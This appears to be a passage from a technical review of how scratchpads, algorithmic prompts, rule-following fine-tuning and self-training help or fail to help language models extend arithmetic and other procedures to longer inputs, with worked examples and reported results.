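Training a language model only on answers doesn't determine which method it learns. The simplest way to supervise the method too is to write out its steps as text and train the model to produce that text before it gives the answer. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) called this text a scratchpad in *Show Your Work*. They wanted to get around a limit of the transformer, which passes each token (here, a single digit or symbol) through the same fixed stack of layers and so can't spend longer on a harder problem before it starts to answer. Writing out the working gives longer problems more tokens and therefore more computation.

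The paper's worked example is 29 + 57. The text below shows 445 + 257 in the same format. The digit after "C:" is the carry, and the notes on the right are not part of the training text.

```
4 4 5 + 2 5 7 , C: 0
4 4 + 2 5 , 2 C: 1        5 + 7 = 12, write 2, carry 1
4 + 2 , 0 2 C: 1          4 + 5 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1
, 7 0 2 C: 0              4 + 2 + 1 = 7, write 7, carry 0
0 7 0 2
7 0 2
```

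On each line, the model removes the last digit of both numbers, puts a new digit at the front of the result and updates the carry, so the line above contains everything it needs. A carry that runs through several columns is no harder than any other, because the model writes it down at every column.

Training uses the ordinary objective for language models. For a problem $x$ whose correct working and answer are the tokens $z_1, \dots, z_T$, the loss is

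$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(z_t \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. During training the model always continues from the correct earlier tokens, a practice known as teacher forcing. When it solves a new problem it has to continue from its own.

Nye and colleagues saw other advantages. The model can look back at a written carry instead of holding it in its activations. Small errors are less likely to build up across steps, because writing a token rounds the state to one of a fixed set of symbols. People can also read the working, which helped the researchers find common errors and improve the format.

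### Longer sums and program traces

To test easy-to-hard generalization, Nye and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of one to eight digits, then tested them on sums of nine and ten digits. Even the largest model failed completely on the longer sums without a scratchpad, but with one, accuracy rose consistently with model size. Two extra digits is a small increase, and Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) later called these results modest in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*.

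The scratchpad models had also trained on more text per problem, and that alone might have taught them something about addition. To check, Nye and colleagues took a model trained with scratchpads and trained it further to answer directly. It did no better than models that had never used a scratchpad. So the gain came mainly from writing out the steps while answering, and the training did not give the model a method it could use without writing them.

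Their other tests used problems no harder than those in training, but they show how much the working helps. On polynomials of degree three or less, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 50.7% with a scratchpad and 31.8% without one. For Python programs, the scratchpad listed each line as the program ran it, followed by the value of every variable. A 137-billion-parameter model correctly predicted the output of short artificial programs 41.5% of the time with this scratchpad and 20% of the time without it.

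The model needed far more training data for programs written by people. After training on only 374 problems, the scratchpad model solved 5.1% of the test problems, fewer than the 10.3% solved by answering directly. The score rose to 26.6% once Nye and colleagues added about 17,000 programs that the model had written itself, 670,904 traces of programs from coding contests and similar sites, and roughly 9 million single lines of code.

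More data also made right answers more likely to come with correct working. The model with the least data gave the right output in 24.6% of individual test cases but an exactly correct trace in only 6.7%, so nearly three-quarters of its right answers came with faulty working. For the model with the most data, the figures were 46.0% and 41.9%. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that the written working produced it, as Barman and colleagues also found with Qwen3-32B's sums.

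### Fine-tuning on short traces, or showing a few in the prompt

Anil and colleagues tried much longer extrapolations with LaMDA, a family of Google language models. One task was to find the parity of a string of bits, meaning whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. The model writes the running parity after each bit in the scratchpad, so for 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 it writes 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0, and the last digit is the answer. The other was to run short programs that set true/false variables, writing the new value after each line. Training covered strings of up to about 20 bits and programs of three to eight operations. The tests went up to 40 bits and 19 operations.

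Models fine-tuned on scratchpads failed on the longer problems in much the same way as models fine-tuned on answers alone. On strings longer than those in training, the models made mistakes even in the early steps, which they got right on shorter strings, so the errors did not simply accumulate over a long calculation.

Anil and colleagues suspected that the models failed on longer strings because the positions were unfamiliar or because they had learned to stop at the usual length. To remove both problems, they padded every string and scratchpad to a constant total length and kept the relevant bit at a constant distance. This helped, but the models still did much worse on long strings. They then trained models with every token blanked out at each step except the latest parity and the next bit. These models generalized perfectly to longer strings. Blanking out irrelevant input bits helped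 more than blanking out earlier parities.

The parity method is to find the next bit and flip the running parity if that bit is a one. The masking results suggest that on longer strings the model still flips the parity correctly but has trouble finding the next bit. Someone who read only the short scratchpads would have had no reason to suspect this, because the model did both steps perfectly there.

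Showing the model the method in the prompt, without changing its weights, gave quite different results. Anil and colleagues rewrote parity as a story about a coin that a series of people flip or leave alone, and put a few solved examples before the question. With examples only three steps long, the largest LaMDA model (128 billion parameters) correctly wrote out a 20-step solution. They describe its accuracy at up to 20 flips as "highly nontrivial".

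The coin story has an advantage over a bare string of bits, since every step carries a number and a person's name that make the place easy to find. But the wording can't be the whole explanation. When Anil and colleagues fine-tuned the model on coin stories without examples in the prompt, it improved overall and got worse at the longest ones. Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt worked better, and the error rate per step then stayed roughly constant as the solutions grew. (If a model errs on 1% of steps at every length, 82% of its 20-step solutions will still be free of errors.)

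On the variable programs, adding examples to the prompt did not clearly improve fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues suggest that examples help only if the pretrained model can already do the task fairly well. As evidence, they rewrote the coin problem in an artificial style that the pretrained model handled badly, and fine-tuning with examples then failed at longer lengths too. This resembles the results with easy science questions, where a few examples seemed to bring out what Llama-2 had already learned. A few short traces may likewise elicit a procedure the model already has, whereas fine-tuning has to build the procedure and can build one that works only at the training lengths.

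### Finding the right place in a longer text

A transformer uses attention to find earlier tokens, weighting each by its relevance to the current one. Most models also have a positional encoding, which supplies the tokens' positions. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, compared five options on transformers with about 107 million parameters, trained from scratch on each task. Absolute encodings give every position its own label. Rotary encodings, which the Llama models use, rotate the network's internal vectors by an angle that grows with position. ALiBi lowers the weight of distant tokens. The encoding from Google's T5 model learns an adjustment for each distance and treats all very long distances alike. The last option was no encoding, which still leaves some position information available because a model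 that can attend only to earlier tokens can compute how many there are.

On longer problems, models with no positional encoding did as well as models with T5's encoding, or better. ALiBi came next, and the absolute and rotary encodings did poorly. Scratchpads did not make up for a poor encoding. They helped with longer addition, but not with the other mathematical and reasoning tasks, which included parity, sorting and evaluating polynomials.

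Kazemnejad and colleagues also divided each scratchpad step into five parts that they could include or leave out: the digits in use, the calculation, its result, the updated carry, and the remaining part of the problem. The choice of parts had a large effect on accuracy. They then measured attention in the addition models that used all five parts. Models with the two best designs split their attention between nearby tokens, such as the current step, and distant ones, such as the original problem. ALiBi models attended mostly to nearby tokens, and the absolute and rotary models spread their attention more evenly. These measurements are averages over the whole network, so they show roughly which tokens the models attended to, but not how the models used the information.

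Zhou and colleagues offered a way to predict which formats will work. They conjecture that, given varied enough training data, a transformer is likely to extend a procedure to longer inputs if one short RASP-L program computes the correct next token at every length. RASP-L is a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. Its programs take inputs of any length and have no loops or branches. They can step to the next or previous position, but they can't do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

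Counting from 2 to 5 is a simple case. The program finds the latest start marker, reads the two numbers after it, and looks at the last number written. If that number is 5, it stops; otherwise it writes the next number up. These steps don't depend on the length of the count. A transformer trained on counts of up to 50 numbers worked almost perfectly on counts of up to 100, and Zhou and colleagues report some evidence that it runs this program.

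Parity has no such program, because the running parity must pass through every bit and RASP-L has no loops. Writing the parity down removes the need for a loop, but the model still has to find the next bit. Zhou and colleagues therefore labelled the bits. The string 0 0 1 1 0 becomes

```
a 0 b 0 c 1 d 1 e 0
```

and its scratchpad is

```
+ c - d +
```

where + means even and − means odd. The scratchpad skips the zeros and lists the label of each one, followed by the new parity. After writing c, the model has only to find c in the problem and move on to the next 1.

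Some runs trained on strings of up to 30 bits solved 50-bit strings perfectly, as did all runs trained on strings of up to 40 bits. Without a scratchpad, the models did no better than chance on strings only five bits longer than their training strings. The labels make the right bit easy to find, so they have much the same effect as Anil and colleagues' masking.

The order of the digits matters in addition too. A model that writes its answer in reverse, starting with the units, needs only the current column and the carry for each digit, whereas a model that writes from the left may need every column to get the first digit right. Zhou and colleagues tested both orders, with labelled digits, on 50-digit sums with the longest possible chains of carries. When the training sums went beyond 40 digits, the models from most runs with reversed answers were perfect, while those that wrote from the left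 did not generalize at all to sums longer than those in training. Writing from the left also worked after they added many more long carry chains to the training data.

Scratchpads can even make a task harder. In the mode task, the model must name the most frequent symbol in a string. A short RASP-L program does this directly, and models trained on answers alone generalized well to longer strings. Even when trained on strings of no more than 10 symbols, they had a median accuracy of 50% at 60 symbols, with 52 possible symbols. Zhou and colleagues then added a scratchpad that seems natural to people but requires a more complex program. The models trained more slowly and did much worse on 50-symbol strings, in their final answers as well as their working. Another version, which did not require sorting the symbols, had a similar effect. This complicates the plan of teaching models human methods,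 because the method people find easiest to follow may be one that a transformer generalizes badly to longer inputs.

### Copying with a small edit

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, looked for a format that would suit any algorithm. They based it on the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and changes one cell of a tape at a time. Each state of the tape is a copy of the one before with a small edit. Earlier work had shown that transformers with a suitable positional encoding can copy longer texts than those in training, so Hou and colleagues wrote every step of the working as an edited copy. Their scratchpad for 4324 + 139 is essentially this:

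```
4324+139
432e+13j (1,3)        4 + 9 = 13, write 3, carry 1
43c+1d (0,63)         2 + 3 + 1 = 6, carry 0
4d+b (0,463)          3 + 1 = 4, carry 0
e+^ (0,4463)          4 + nothing = 4, carry 0
4463
```

Letters mark the digits being added, from a for 0 to j for 9. The brackets hold the carry and the result so far. The positional encoding restricts some attention heads (the units that carry out attention in parallel) to the nearest few tokens, and lets the others attend to everything without information about position.

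A 150-million-parameter model trained to add numbers of up to 50 digits got 98% of 100-digit sums right. If errors are independent, that is about one faulty line of working in 5,000. For multiplication, also at twice the training length, accuracy was 97.1% when the second number had one digit and 96.8% when it had three. Another model learned to run gradient descent, the standard procedure for fitting a model to data, processing one example at a time. It trained on runs of up to 50 examples and was still more than 95% accurate on runs of 80, allowing for small rounding errors.

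In the addition test, the model could attend only to the latest 500 tokens. Lines of working for a 100-digit sum start at about 200 tokens each, so the original problem soon falls outside that window and the model must work from the lines it has written. This side effect is useful because in most scratchpad experiments the model could in principle ignore its working and go back to the question.

Hou and colleagues also proved that a RASP program of about $n$ lines can simulate a Turing machine for a number of steps exponential in $n$, as long as the machine stays within its input and no run of $n$ symbols repeats. The program copies by finding an earlier match for the last $n$ symbols and continuing from there, so a repeated run would make it unclear where to continue. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Results on longer sums varied considerably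 with the random starting weights, and on some tasks accuracy fell at lengths just beyond those in training. Hou and colleagues also trained models on ten randomly generated Turing machines. The models were nearly perfect on tapes two to three times as long as those in training, but the test covered only one step of the machine at a time.

### When the supervised text gives the next step away

More supervision is not always better, because the text meant to teach a model to search can also give it a shortcut around the search. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) explains how this happens in the path-star task. In this task, several arms of equal length lead out from a central node. The model receives all the links in shuffled order, along with the centre and the end of one arm, and must write out that arm starting from the centre. In one example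 with 12 arms, the centre is node 29, the end is node 2, and the answer is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2.

The only real choice is the step from 29 to 12, which requires the model to trace the arm back from node 2. However, teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier nodes during training. Given 12, the model can find 6 by looking up a single link, then 59 in the same way. Predicting these later nodes trains the model to look up links, and only predicting 12 trains it to trace the arm back. A model that guesses the first step and looks up the rest would predict about 82% of the tokens in this answer correctly during training, but in use it would get only one in twelve whole answers right.

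Bachmann and Nagarajan, who devised the task in 2024, took the failure as evidence that next-token training is inadequate for planning. Frydenlund disagrees, because small changes make the task learnable. One change is to blank out or replace some of the earlier nodes during training, so that the model has to follow several links at once. Naming a random node on the arm instead of its end also works, as does mixing graphs of different sizes, even though both leave the shortcut available. Frydenlund therefore argues that the model learns the task because training includes smaller versions of the same search, and that blocking the shortcut is not essential. These results hold only for small graphs, with two to five arms, and every remedy did worse as the graphs grew.

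In the original task, the harmful supervision is in the answer, but a scratchpad can have the same fault. Frydenlund avoided a scratchpad that wrote out every arm in full, because the model could again predict each node from the one before. A scratchpad that lists the correct arm backwards, from its end to the centre, made the task trivial, because each lookup is then a step of the search. When the scratchpad could list the arm's nodes in any order, the models did not find the backward order by themselves, though it is obvious to a person, and only some runs succeeded. Models trained on scratchpads that paired the first and last node of each arm succeeded in 4 of 80 runs.

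### The computation behind each token

Scratchpad training is a pathway objective for text. The reference state $s_t$ is a written step, and the loss compares it with the step the model writes. No term scores the hidden state $h_t$ behind that step, so the computation behind each token is as unconstrained as in training on answers alone. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes the related point that scratchpads preserve intermediate states but don't constrain or check the move from one state to the next.

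To work out the second carry in 445 + 257, the model might add 4, 5 and 1, or it might recall the result from a stored table of 200 cases (ten digits times ten digits times two possible carries). Either method would work on numbers of any length. The model also has to find the two digits. It might always take the last digit before the plus sign and the last before the comma, or it might have a separate rule for each problem length in its training data. Both ways of finding the digits produce the same text on the training problems, but only the first still works on longer ones.

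A model's computation can also change while its written working stays the same. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter model on working in Indonesian that follows a school method of doing arithmetic from left to right. To find out whether the model used its written steps, they blocked attention from one step to an earlier step and measured how much less probable the correct text became. If the model follows the procedure, blocking a step it needs should lower that probability more than blocking an irrelevant one. They also probed the activations for intermediate results.

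They report that the model first learned the procedure and later began retrieving intermediate results without working them out step by step, in a kind of mental arithmetic. The training objective was the same throughout, and it scores a correct line the same whichever way the model produces it. Retrieval at least partly replaced the procedure even though the problems got no harder. Retrieval might well fail on longer numbers, for which the model has nothing stored, but the reported accuracy of just over 80% doesn't measure this because it covers only new problems similar to those in training.

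Nearly all the evidence for scratchpads on longer problems consists of scores. Anil and colleagues checked the written steps one by one and controlled which tokens the model could use, and Kazemnejad and colleagues measured where addition models directed their attention. Neither group tested whether the models used the same computation to produce a step on long problems as on short ones.

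## Explaining a procedure in the prompt

A scratchpad shows each carry but not the rule that produces it. In the units and tens columns of 182 + 376, 2 + 6 carries 0 and 8 + 7 carries 1. Those columns fit the ordinary rule, but they also fit a rule that carries unless both digits are even, or one in which the units never carry and the tens always do. *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (Zhou, Nova and colleagues, 2022) argued that a model can't be relied on to pick the right rule from such examples. It proposed algorithmic prompting, which puts a few worked examples in the prompt with every step and rule spelled out, and changes no weights. Hattie Zhou, who led this work, also led the later RASP-L study.

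In simplified notation, their working for the first two columns of 445 + 257 would look like this:

```
Digits left: 4 4 5 and 2 5 7. Carry in: 0.
Column sum: 5 + 7 + 0 = 12. Remainder after dividing by 10: 2.
Answer so far: 2. New carry: (12 - 2) / 10 = 1.
```

Digits left: 4 4 and 2 5. Carry in: 1.
Column sum: 4 + 5 + 1 = 10. Remainder after dividing by 10: 0.
Answer so far: 0 2. New carry: (10 - 0) / 10 = 1.
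```

For a column that adds up to $s$, the carry is $(s - s \bmod 10)/10$, where $s \bmod 10$ is the remainder when $s$ is divided by 10. An ordinary worked example would show only that 445 + 257 = 445 + 200 + 57 = 645 + 57 = 702, which leaves the last and hardest addition unexplained.

### From five digits to nineteen

Zhou and colleagues gave Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, three worked sums with answers of at most five digits. The test went up to 19 digits, beyond which the working started to exceed the model's 8,000-token window. They wrote similar prompts for three other tasks.

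| Task | Longest example in the prompt | Test length | Algorithmic prompt | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5 digits | 19 digits | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Subtraction | 5 digits | 14 digits | 65.6% | 16.7% |
| Multiplication | 6 digits | 7 digits | 79.7% | 5.5% |
| Parity | 8 bits | 20 bits | 95.0% | 50.0% |

For addition and subtraction, the baseline is a prompt whose examples give only the answers. For multiplication it is a prompt with ordinary worked examples, and for parity it is guessing. Multiplication hardly tests extrapolation, since the test answers are only one digit longer than those in the examples. Parity is a better test, and accuracy there was still around 80% at 30 bits, whereas the few-shot scratchpad of Anil and colleagues had fallen to chance at about five.

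Much of the gain came from removing ambiguity. The original scratchpad format did extremely badly as a prompt for addition, but writing out each column's sum and new carry improved it a lot. Taking the carry equations out of the algorithmic prompt lowered accuracy significantly. Accuracy also fell when the model had to pick out a digit by its position instead of copying the remaining digits and taking the last one.

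To check whether Codex was following the procedure, Zhou and colleagues put mistakes into the prompt, such as 8 + 6 + 0 = 15, where the 6 should have been a 7. Mistakes in a few steps had little effect on accuracy, but mistakes in every step brought it close to zero. With the correct prompt, every right answer came with fully correct working, unlike Qwen3-32B's sums. But Codex still relied on what it had learned before. Accuracy fell considerably when the researchers took a version of the prompt with most of the English removed and replaced the keywords Len and Max with Str and Min, which mean other things in programming.

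Codex never got a column's sum wrong. In more than half of its wrong answers, it had miscopied the remaining digits of the second number. Most mistakes came early in the working, when it had the most digits to copy. Anil and colleagues' fine-tuned models had a similar weakness on parity.

### Combining procedures and using them in word problems

A single prompt can teach more than one procedure. With two worked additions and four worked subtractions in the prompt, Codex added almost as well as it did with additions alone. Taking out the additions made it worse at subtraction, and replacing them with two more subtractions restored its accuracy. So an addition example helped with subtraction about as much as another subtraction example did.

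Zhou and colleagues also taught Codex to build longer procedures from shorter ones, adding several numbers two at a time and multiplying by repeated addition (3 × 7 as 7 + 7 + 7). A single example of each new procedure worked much better when the prompt also included two examples of ordinary addition. These results exclude some of the longest problems, because their working did not fit in the context window.

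Word problems were harder because the model had to decide what to add before adding. When the prompt mixed the addition procedure with ordinary reasoning about the story, the reasoning got much worse. Zhou and colleagues therefore used two copies of the model, one to reason about the story and one to do the sums. On about 50 problems with large numbers, this raised the share of right answers from 27.4% to 55.8%. The accuracy of the sums rose from 61.9% to 98.4%. However, the share of problems that the model set up correctly fell from 70.6% to 57.7%, apparently because the special markers for calling the second copy still interfered with the reasoning.

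### Stacking blocks

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, had much less success with Blocksworld. In this classic planning problem, a hand that holds one block at a time must rearrange blocks into given stacks. They wrote prompts of varying generality and tried them on 261 simple problems. In each problem, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a stated order, so a person only has to find the bottom block and work upwards.

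| Prompt | Problems it should cover | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | – | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | Any | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples that check each move and list the blocks' positions | Any planning problem in the same formal language | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples that take every stack apart and rebuild | All of Blocksworld | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
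| Examples that build one stack from the table | Only problems like these | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

The examples in the most specific of these prompts used stacks of two and three blocks, and the tests used stacks of up to 20. Accuracy fell steeply with every prompt as the stacks grew, and the benefit disappeared once the stacks were a few blocks taller than those in the examples.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns rather than learn the procedure, and that only the most specific prompt gives close to the full benefit. Their results don't really support the second claim, since GPT-4 got most of the benefit from the prompt that covers all of Blocksworld, and Claude 3 Opus did better with that prompt than with the narrower one.

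They have better evidence for pattern matching from two simpler tasks, where they also tried examples with incorrect reasoning. On coin flips, GPT-4-Turbo scored 96.8% with incorrect examples and 98.9% with correct ones. When it had to join the last letters of a list of words, the scores were 48.2% and 51.1%. The model can't be learning much of a procedure from examples that help almost as much when their reasoning is wrong. Codex's accuracy, by contrast, collapsed when every worked step was wrong.

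Stechly and colleagues also argue that the failures on longer problems are not due to small errors adding up. They tested models on nested expressions such as 3/(9 − (5 + 1)), where every intermediate result is a single digit from 1 to 9. Only 118 calculations can come up, and every model got all of them right in isolation, yet accuracy fell as the expressions grew. But a model working through a long expression also has to find the next operation and copy what remains, which the isolated calculations don't test.

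The two teams' results may differ partly because of what their prompts include. Zhou and colleagues' addition prompt gives both the rule for the next step and all the digits it needs. None of the Blocksworld prompts combines a full list of block positions with an explanation of how to choose the next move; one has the list and two have the explanation. No one has tested this possibility, and the tasks and models also differed.

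### Training a model to follow stated rules

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, put the rules in the input and fine-tuned the model to follow them. They first showed why scratchpads might not be enough. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to add numbers from 0 to 99, but held out every sum in which both numbers were between 40 and 60. With scratchpads, the model got 42 + 43 right but failed on 47 + 48, whose tens column needs 4 + 4 + 1, a step that no training example contained. One would expect this failure from a model that looks up each step in a stored table instead of adding.

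Rule-following fine-tuning gives the model a Python program for column addition along with each problem. The model learns to quote each line of the program before carrying it out and to write down how the variables change. After training on numbers of up to five digits, Llama-2-7B got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% with scratchpads. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 training examples to get over 95% of 12-digit sums right.

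The models always chose the right line of the program but sometimes carried it out wrongly. For instance, when the line was to remove the last digit from 9, 0, 7, 6, 9, 3, 7, a model would occasionally remove two digits. The models again had trouble copying a long list.

Yi Hu's group then tested whether practice at following rules carries over to new tasks. Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers*, trained Qwen2.5 models on 76 tasks with stated rules, mostly programming exercises, at lengths 1 to 15. They then fine-tuned the models on each of 12 new tasks at lengths 1 to 5, and tested them at lengths up to 30. Accuracy declined fairly slowly for the 7-billion-parameter model and hardly at all for the 32-billion-parameter one. Models that trained only on the new task did worse. (Lengths 6 to 15 were not entirely unfamiliar, though, because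 the first round of training included loops that long.)

A large share of the errors came from repeating a loop too many or too few times, and the first round of training made these errors smaller. So the models may have learned mainly to keep count, which helps with almost any procedure. The benefit persisted on the one task that Hu and colleagues tried with rules in plain English, so it doesn't depend on particular Python commands.

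### Tower of Hanoi and its critics

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models, which write out long working before answering, on puzzles that can be made steadily larger. In one of them, Tower of Hanoi, the player moves $n$ disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so ten disks need 1,023. Accuracy collapsed beyond a certain number of disks, and putting the algorithm in the prompt did not change that number.

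One possible reason is that the models already knew this famous algorithm, so the prompt added nothing new. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle about swapping two groups of pieces along a row, and report that it supports the same conclusion. They take this to mean that the models have trouble carrying out steps, even when given the method.

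A model's accuracy can collapse suddenly without the model switching methods. If each move had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, a model would solve 88% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with seven disks, 36% with ten and under 2% with twelve. But the same error rate can't explain the results on both puzzles, because Checker Jumping takes fewer moves and the models failed at it sooner.

Critics replied that the models were running into limits on the length of their output. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimates that listing the moves takes about ten tokens each, or roughly 5,100 tokens for nine disks. It concedes that most models failed well before their token limits, but argues that they cut the list short, sometimes writing that they did so to save space. It also points out that the models could write a short program to solve the puzzle. But a model that can write the program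 doesn't necessarily run the same method when it lists the moves itself. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for Tower of Hanoi. The models never ran out, and the paper concludes that the token limit was not the main problem.

Another objection concerns River Crossing, where pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that some of the original puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed them. Shojaee and colleagues answer that most models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves. The objection doesn't affect the supplied-algorithm result for Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution.

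Later models have not clearly overcome the problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and still reports a sharp collapse in performance on Tower of Hanoi once the solution gets too long. Stronger models have come out since, so the number of disks at which performance collapses should not be treated as fixed.

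Other recent papers examine what goes wrong. *LEAD* (2026) supplies the best strategy for Tower of Hanoi and a version of Checker Jumping, and makes the model write the position after every move, which separates errors in choosing a move from errors in carrying it out. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives models detailed pseudocode for choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. As the list grew, every model's accuracy fell along the curve that the paper's model of errors predicts. This suggests that errors in execution can account for the decline without any breakdown in reasoning.

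### What a correct step leaves open

As with scratchpads, correct written steps don't show how the model computed them, even when the prompt states the rule. The addition prompt calculates the carry from a column sum of 15 as (15 − 5)/10 = 1. Codex might do that subtraction and division, but it might also copy the first digit of 15, write 1 whenever the sum has two digits, or recall that 8 + 7 + 0 gives a carry of 1. All of these methods produce the same text in every column when two numbers are added, because two digits and a carry never add up to more than 19.

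The difference would matter if the model had to add three numbers at once. A column of 9 + 9 + 9 makes 27 and should carry 2, but a model that writes 1 for any two-digit sum would carry 1. (Zhou and colleagues' procedure for several numbers adds them two at a time, so it would not reveal this.)

Testing on longer sums doesn't solve the problem. A hundred sums of 19-digit numbers contain 1,900 columns, but these mostly repeat the same 200 combinations of two digits and a carry. If two computations $f$ and $g$ give the same result in every case that comes up, then

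$$P(n \text{ correct steps} \mid f) = P(n \text{ correct steps} \mid g)$$

for any $n$, and the correct steps are no evidence for one over the other. A long correct run does show that the model can keep its place and copy accurately, which is where many of the failures in these experiments occurred.

By putting mistakes in their prompt, Zhou and colleagues showed that Codex's output depended on the worked steps, but not how it computed each step. A better test has to include steps where the candidate computations give different results. Hu and colleagues included such a step when they held out 4 + 4 + 1, but they were testing GPT-2 with scratchpads on two-digit sums, not a model following stated rules on longer ones. For longer problems, all three teams examined only answers and written steps, not the models' activations.

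## Extending the range in small steps by self-training

The models in the earlier sections had to go from easy to hard tasks in one jump, for example from five-digit sums to nineteen-digit ones. The alternative is to take small steps repeatedly. A model trained on ten-digit sums usually gets many eleven-digit sums right, so it can be retrained on its own answers to those and then try twelve digits. People supply correct answers only for the starting range.

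Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. They mostly used small transformers with 14 million parameters and no positional encoding, trained from scratch on one task each. In round $r$, the previous model $M_{r-1}$ labels a new set of problems, usually 50,000, that are one step harder:

$$D_r = \{(x_i, M_{r-1}(x_i))\}$$

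Training then continues on this set and all the earlier ones, including the original set $D_0$ with its correct answers. For the harder tasks, a filter first removes labels that look doubtful.

| Task | Correct answers supplied up to | Range after self-training | Filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits reversed | 16 digits | 100 digits | None | – |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 symbols | Over 120 symbols | None | – |
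| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | 70 digits, over 98% right | Length | Collapse within ten rounds |
| Multiplication with written working | 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits | Length and voting | 13.7% right at 6 × 6 after seven rounds |
| Shortest path in a maze | 9 steps | 30 steps | Voting | Collapse |

As in Zhou and colleagues' RASP-L experiments, addition is easier with the digits reversed. The model doesn't need to write down the carry, because it can work it out from the previous column. If the two digits in that column add to 9 and the model wrote 0, there was a carry into that column and there is one into the next. If it wrote 9, there was no carry.

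The steps have to be small. Going straight from 5 × 5 to 6 × 6 multiplication worked badly, so Lee and colleagues lengthened one number at a time. In later rounds the models could manage larger steps, and a faster schedule reached 10 × 10 in 19 rounds instead of 41. For addition and copying, however, they chose the larger steps using test scores, which require correct answers to the harder problems. They acknowledge that those answers would not usually be available.

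### What the filters can check

The length filter relies on the models' tendency to drop digits or skip steps on problems slightly beyond their range, which makes their answers too short. It removes answers that are much shorter than the longest in the batch (more than ten tokens shorter, for multiplication). It can't detect a wrong digit in an answer of the right length. In reversed addition, most wrong digits were off by one, as a missed carry would cause.

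To filter solutions by voting, Lee and colleagues trained five multiplication models with different random seeds and kept a solution only if at least four models produced it. On products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the solutions that passed the vote were right. Models that erred independently would almost never agree on a wrong product, so the remaining 6.7% are probably mistakes that the models share, which voting can't remove. Voting also worked less well when all five models trained on the same self-generated data, presumably because this made their mistakes more alike.

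A short program can check a maze solution by confirming that each move follows a link and that the path ends at the goal. These mazes have no loops, so a path that passes both tests without revisiting a point must be the shortest. Filtering with such a program worked about as well as voting, and checking only the moves helped more than checking only the end point.

Agreement among a model's answers is a weaker sign of correctness on problems that models often get wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), a vision-language model was trained on its own majority answers to questions about charts. On types of chart where the majority was already wrong, notably scatter plots, it then gave the wrong answer more consistently,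 though the size of this effect varied.

A filter can also remove every example of something the model needs to learn. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built labels for hard problems from a model's answers to easier parts. To label 1133 + 2244, they joined 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 to get 3377. This method gives a wrong label when a carry crosses the join, so 1160 + 2245 becomes 33105 instead of 3405. When these cases were left in, accuracy rose at first and then fell. Models trained without them kept improving up to 23 digits and could also solve sums with a carry across the join, perhaps because they had learned to carry inside the blocks.

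The same approach failed on another task, finding the longest run of one symbol in a string. Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, but the composed label gives the longer of the two original runs, four 1s. After the filter removed such cases, no remaining label contained a run longer than those in its parts. Overall accuracy was still high, because long runs across the join are rare. On strings where the joined run was three symbols longer than any run in the parts, accuracy was close to zero, with or without the filter.

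### How errors build up

Suppose that in each round a fraction $e$ of the labels that were still sound goes wrong, and that errors are never repaired. After $k$ rounds the sound fraction is about

$$(1 - e)^k.$$

With $e = 1\%$, 82% of the labels are sound after 20 rounds. With $e = 5\%$, only 36% are.

The formula is often too pessimistic. Ordinary addition was still over 98% accurate at 70 digits after 60 rounds, which fits the formula only if $e$ is about 0.03%. Each round uses new problems, so a wrong label on one sum doesn't pass directly to another, and the model can treat scattered errors as noise. When Lee and colleagues replaced labels on 19-digit reversed sums with random numbers of the same length, performance held up well even with 80% of the labels random.

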